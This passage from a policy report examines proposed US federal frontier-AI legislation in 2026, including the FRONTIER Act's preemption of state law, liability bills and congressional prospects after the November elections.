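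A few proposals go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal safety agency. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Current models can already do both to some extent, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how the final text combined the criteria.

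Other bills would rely on lawsuits. Trahan's CLAIM Act and a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers or operators. The bills could spare victims some of the arguments about legal duty that make negligence cases difficult.

### The Senate talks and the blocked bill

Senate leaders have discussed a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The negotiators included Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. A company could use its framework as evidence that it had been careful, but a court might decide that this was not enough. Because the duty is so broad, developers might not learn what counts as reasonable until after something had gone wrong. The talks had not produced a law by December.

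On 29 September, Cruz blocked a bill that would have required companies to give the government access to models for 45 days before release, 15 days longer than the voluntary period in Trump's June order. The same day, Trump announced a voluntary alternative, the White House accord, which six companies signed.

Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have their own bill. In a separate policy framework in July, Warner proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models, and a ban on software designed to get around the models' safety controls. He told Raw Story he wasn't sure every company would have handled the release of a model like Mythos as responsibly as Anthropic did.

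### Whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act's effect on state law has caused more argument than its safety rules. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" could be read as protecting existing laws, but the sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

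This makes federal law a ceiling that states cannot exceed. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make federal law a floor. It would keep stronger state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The table applies both approaches to some existing and invented state rules, assuming the other federal terms stay as they were in July.

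| State rule | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 15 days (California) | Displaced | Displaced by the 72-hour federal deadline |
| Report incidents within 24 hours (invented) | Displaced | Survives |
| Yearly outside audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Displaced | Depends on which audit is more protective |
| Use a particular safeguard before release (invented) | Probably survives | Survives |
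| General consumer protection and negligence law | Survives | Survives |

The safeguard rule would probably survive because the July text does not list safeguards among the areas closed to states. A state could therefore order a frontier developer to install a filter but not to publish a report about it, which seems odd for a bill meant to reduce the burden on developers. The ceiling also covers developers too small for the federal rules, so a state could not require even a basic incident report from them.

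In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal transparency and audit rules. For California, this would mean shorter reporting deadlines and daily penalties. The main loss would be the freedom to strengthen those rules later.

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the first draft's three-year freeze on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One signatory was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier safety bill died after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a December panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The July bill displaces fewer state laws than the draft, but its preemption has no end date.

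Industry groups want the same rules in every state. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the panel that differing state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate covers state AI laws in general and is of little use for judging the cost of three statutes that apply mainly to a few very large developers.

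Safety groups liked much of the federal framework but objected to its preemption of state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for its preemption and for lacking the whistleblower protection included in the June draft. Under the July text, an employee could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

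The sponsors have partly answered these complaints. Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says the public comments on the draft led to a more targeted bill with uniform standards. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, which has been in committee since May 2025. Trahan's November outline is the largest concession to the states, but Obernolte had not endorsed it by the end of that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

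A floor would still leave companies with different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which rules were more protective. For example, a state law might set a later reporting deadline than the federal law but define incidents more broadly. Congress could reduce such disputes by letting courts compare individual requirements instead of whole statutes. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggests making the federal law as strong as the best state laws. States would then have less reason to add to it.

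### Prospects for 2027

Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current session ends, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July and had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan had not released the full text of its next version by the end of November, so that version will probably start over in the new Congress.

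Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, opposes a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and his Democratic successor could bring forward bills he opposed.

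The Democratic majorities are too small to make law without Republican votes. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and, based on the 259 House seats Democrats had won by 1 December, about 31 Republican representatives.

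Jung (2026) notes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Trump has said there "MUST" be a single federal standard for AI. A federal floor that states could exceed would give him little of what he wants, while a ceiling that they could not exceed would lose the support of many Democrats. A deal may be possible in which federal law sets the form and deadline of incident reports nationwide but lets states require stronger safeguards. Companies would get one reporting system, and states would keep the power that could do the most to prevent harm. But Trump, who said in September that existing powers were adequate, would also have to accept new duties for developers.

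Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be broad. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, and Democrats have gained full control of six more state governments. If more states pass frontier safety laws, AI companies will have a stronger reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniform rules.

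A narrower bill has a better chance of passing. A bill to fund the institute would impose no requirements on companies, and Obernolte and Kratsios both support giving the institute more resources. Members could also attach a measure to legislation that the president wants to sign, as supporters of tighter chip export controls are trying to do with the annual defence bill.
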